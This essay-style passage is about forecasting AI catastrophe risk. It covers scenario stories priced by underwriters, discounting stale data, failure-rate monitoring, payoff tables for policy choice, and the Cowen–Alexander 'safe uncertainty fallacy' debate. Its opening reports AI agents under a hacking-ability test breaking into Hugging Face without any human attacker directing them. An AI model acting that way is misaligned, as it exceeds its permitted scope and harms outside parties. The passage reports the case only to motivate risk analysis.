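All nine of Murray and colleagues' scenarios begin with human attackers. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking abilities, and no human attacker had sent them. More accurate estimates for the nine scenarios would not have covered that case.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the central problem in estimating the risk of advanced AI to be that analysts can't list the possible disasters. People tend to expect only the kinds that have happened before. They contrast this with testing a new drug, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it.

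Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The groups would repeat this regularly. They modelled the proposal on a United States programme that asks insurers to estimate what they would pay out after imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta.

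The mathematical case starts from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from however many disasters occur:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into kinds that have happened, kinds people have imagined but not seen, and kinds nobody has imagined. Suppose these cause average losses of 10, 5 and 20 units a year. An analyst who uses only history will estimate 10, and one who adds the imagined disasters will estimate 15. The true figure is 35, so both estimates are too low, but the second is closer.

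The improvement depends on how the underwriters price the imagined disasters. If they price them at 60 units a year instead of 5, the total is 70, which is further from 35 than the historical estimate was. This could easily happen, because people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can picture vividly. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the underwriters independent of the writers, which might help.

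The terrorism programme is a precedent for only part of the proposal, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate losses but are not asked for a probability. The chance of that exact bomb exploding on that corner is practically zero, so an underwriter would first have to decide which wider class of attacks it represents, which is again the reference class problem.

Nobody has yet shown that the remedy works for AI. Carpenter and colleagues' evidence is a mathematical model in which, under certain assumptions, the remedy works better than relying on history alone. They accept that it can't eliminate the deepest uncertainty. Writers can't know how many possible disasters they have missed, no matter how many stories they write. But a story can be useful without a probability. For example, a company that had imagined its test agents attacking another company might have isolated them better.

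### Keeping estimates current

Familiar dangers also change. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, and now increasingly just steals it. They expect that analysts will need to update their models constantly and sometimes replace them.

A forecaster can adapt by giving old data less weight. Suppose she halves the weight of a month's data every two years. A record without incidents, however long, will count for at most about 35 months, and her 95 per cent upper bound on the monthly chance of an incident can't fall below about 8 per cent. If she halves the weight every six months, the bound can't fall below 28 per cent. If she gave ten years without incidents full weight, the bound would be 2.5 per cent. Discounting reduces the influence of stale evidence but stops her from ever becoming confident that the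 risk is low. Murray and colleagues worried that data more than a year old might mislead them, but often used older data because they had so little.

A forecaster can also watch for signs that a risk has changed. Suppose engineers run 100 independent tests of an AI system every week, and it normally fails 1 per cent of them. If they investigate whenever they see at least four failures in a week, they will have about one false alarm a year. If the failure rate rises to 3 per cent, they will take almost three weeks on average to notice. Investigating at three failures cuts the delay to less than two weeks, but causes about four false alarms a year. No such rule works for a catastrophe that happens at most once, so the engineers have to watch for lesser failures and hope these give warning.

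Stating the conditions an estimate assumes makes it easier to use correctly. The ransomware estimate, for example, holds for AI that can solve particular tasks, criminals who can bypass safeguards, and defences like those of recent years. If one of these conditions changes, a reader knows not to rely on the estimate. But she may then have no estimate when she most needs one. A forecaster can also protect her reputation by listing so many conditions that at least one always fails.

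Finally, a forecaster can set a date for the next estimate and agree to make it sooner if a company releases a much more capable model. Touzet and colleagues also recommend regular updates as evidence arrives. Updating mostly takes experts' time. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, it will grow by about 60 per cent during a three-month round of expert estimates. Analysts can save time by reusing estimates that experts have already made for harder tasks, as Murray and colleagues planned, but only until AI solves all the tasks.

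### Choosing a policy

An official may have to choose a policy while experts still disagree about the probability of a serious danger. The payoffs below are invented, and include the cost of each policy and the harm that would remain. General defences, such as better computer security, are useful even if AI isn't very dangerous. The third option adds preparations to restrict AI if a warning sign appears.

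| Policy | Danger slight | Danger grave | Average if 1% chance of grave danger | Average if 20% | Average if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | −100 | −1.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| General defences | +2 | −60 | +1.4 | −10.4 | −29.0 |
| Defences and prepared limits | −1 | −35 | −1.3 | −7.8 | −18.0 |
| Strict limits now | −10 | −20 | −10.1 | −12.0 | −15.0 |

An official who maximises expected value chooses the policy with the best average outcome. This is general defences if the chance of grave danger is below about 11 per cent, prepared limits if it is between 11 and 37.5 per cent, and strict limits if it is higher. She only needs to know which of these ranges the probability falls in.

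If she instead guards against the worst plausible case, she should choose strict limits, because their worst result is −20. Somebody still has to judge which cases are plausible, even though the rule uses no explicit probabilities. If a ban might fail and leave people less able to oversee dangerous AI, as Grossi suggested, the worst result of strict limits could be −110, and the same rule would reject them. The rule also gives the same answer whether the chance of grave danger is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

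She could also look for a policy that does reasonably well across all the estimates she takes seriously. If these run from 1 to 50 per cent, prepared limits are never more than 3 units worse than the best policy, while general defences can be 14 units worse and strict limits more than 11. This approach suits people who can't agree on a probability, but they still have to agree on the range. If they considered only estimates below 10 per cent, general defences would be the best policy at every estimate.

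Safety-critical industries often combine these approaches. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them use probabilities for most risks but set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The researchers would like AI companies to do the same. This is difficult because developers don't understand their models well enough to guarantee that a given event won't happen.

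Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so they prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. General defences meet this condition. They are also better than no new measures in both columns, so an official need not estimate a probability to prefer them to doing nothing.

But a policy should also help enough if the risk is high, when general defences still leave a loss of 60. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition would rule out prepared limits, which lose 1 unit if the danger is slight but prevent 25 more units of loss than general defences if it is grave. People accept this kind of loss when they buy fire insurance, knowing they will lose the premium if their house never burns. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about restricting people's freedom on a hunch is a stronger objection to strict limits than to spending a little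 on preparation.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people conclude from the lack of reliable estimates that AI development should go ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would do, he wrote, and it was still good on the whole that people went ahead with fire. He thinks that people who reason their way into worrying about extinction give themselves the illusion that the future is predictable, and that stories of destruction come easily because destroying is simpler than building.

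In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that Cowen was reasoning from "we can't predict anything about it" to "it'll be fine", which Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. He gives the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but this uncertainty would not be a good reason to relax.

Alexander considers several ways to defend the argument. Cowen might mean that new technologies rarely kill everyone, but that faces the reference class problem, since AI could also be compared to a new species. He might mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, but then the probability depends on how the outcomes are divided, as it did with the principle of indifference. Or he might mean that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this to early in the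 coronavirus pandemic, when doctors took a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as reassuring.

Alexander is right that ignorance alone doesn't make an outcome safe, but it doesn't make one dangerous either, so his own estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction has to rest on arguments about AI. Cowen can also be read as arguing that we should generally go ahead with new technologies because doing so has worked well so far. That argument is more reasonable, but it relies on a biased record, since nobody would be here to count a technology that had killed everyone.

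One can argue against strict limits because of the benefits they would forgo, instead of because the risk is unknown. Suppose those lost benefits raise the loss from strict limits when the danger is slight from 10 units, as in the table above, to 50. An official should then prefer strict limits to prepared limits only if she puts the chance of grave danger above about 77 per cent.
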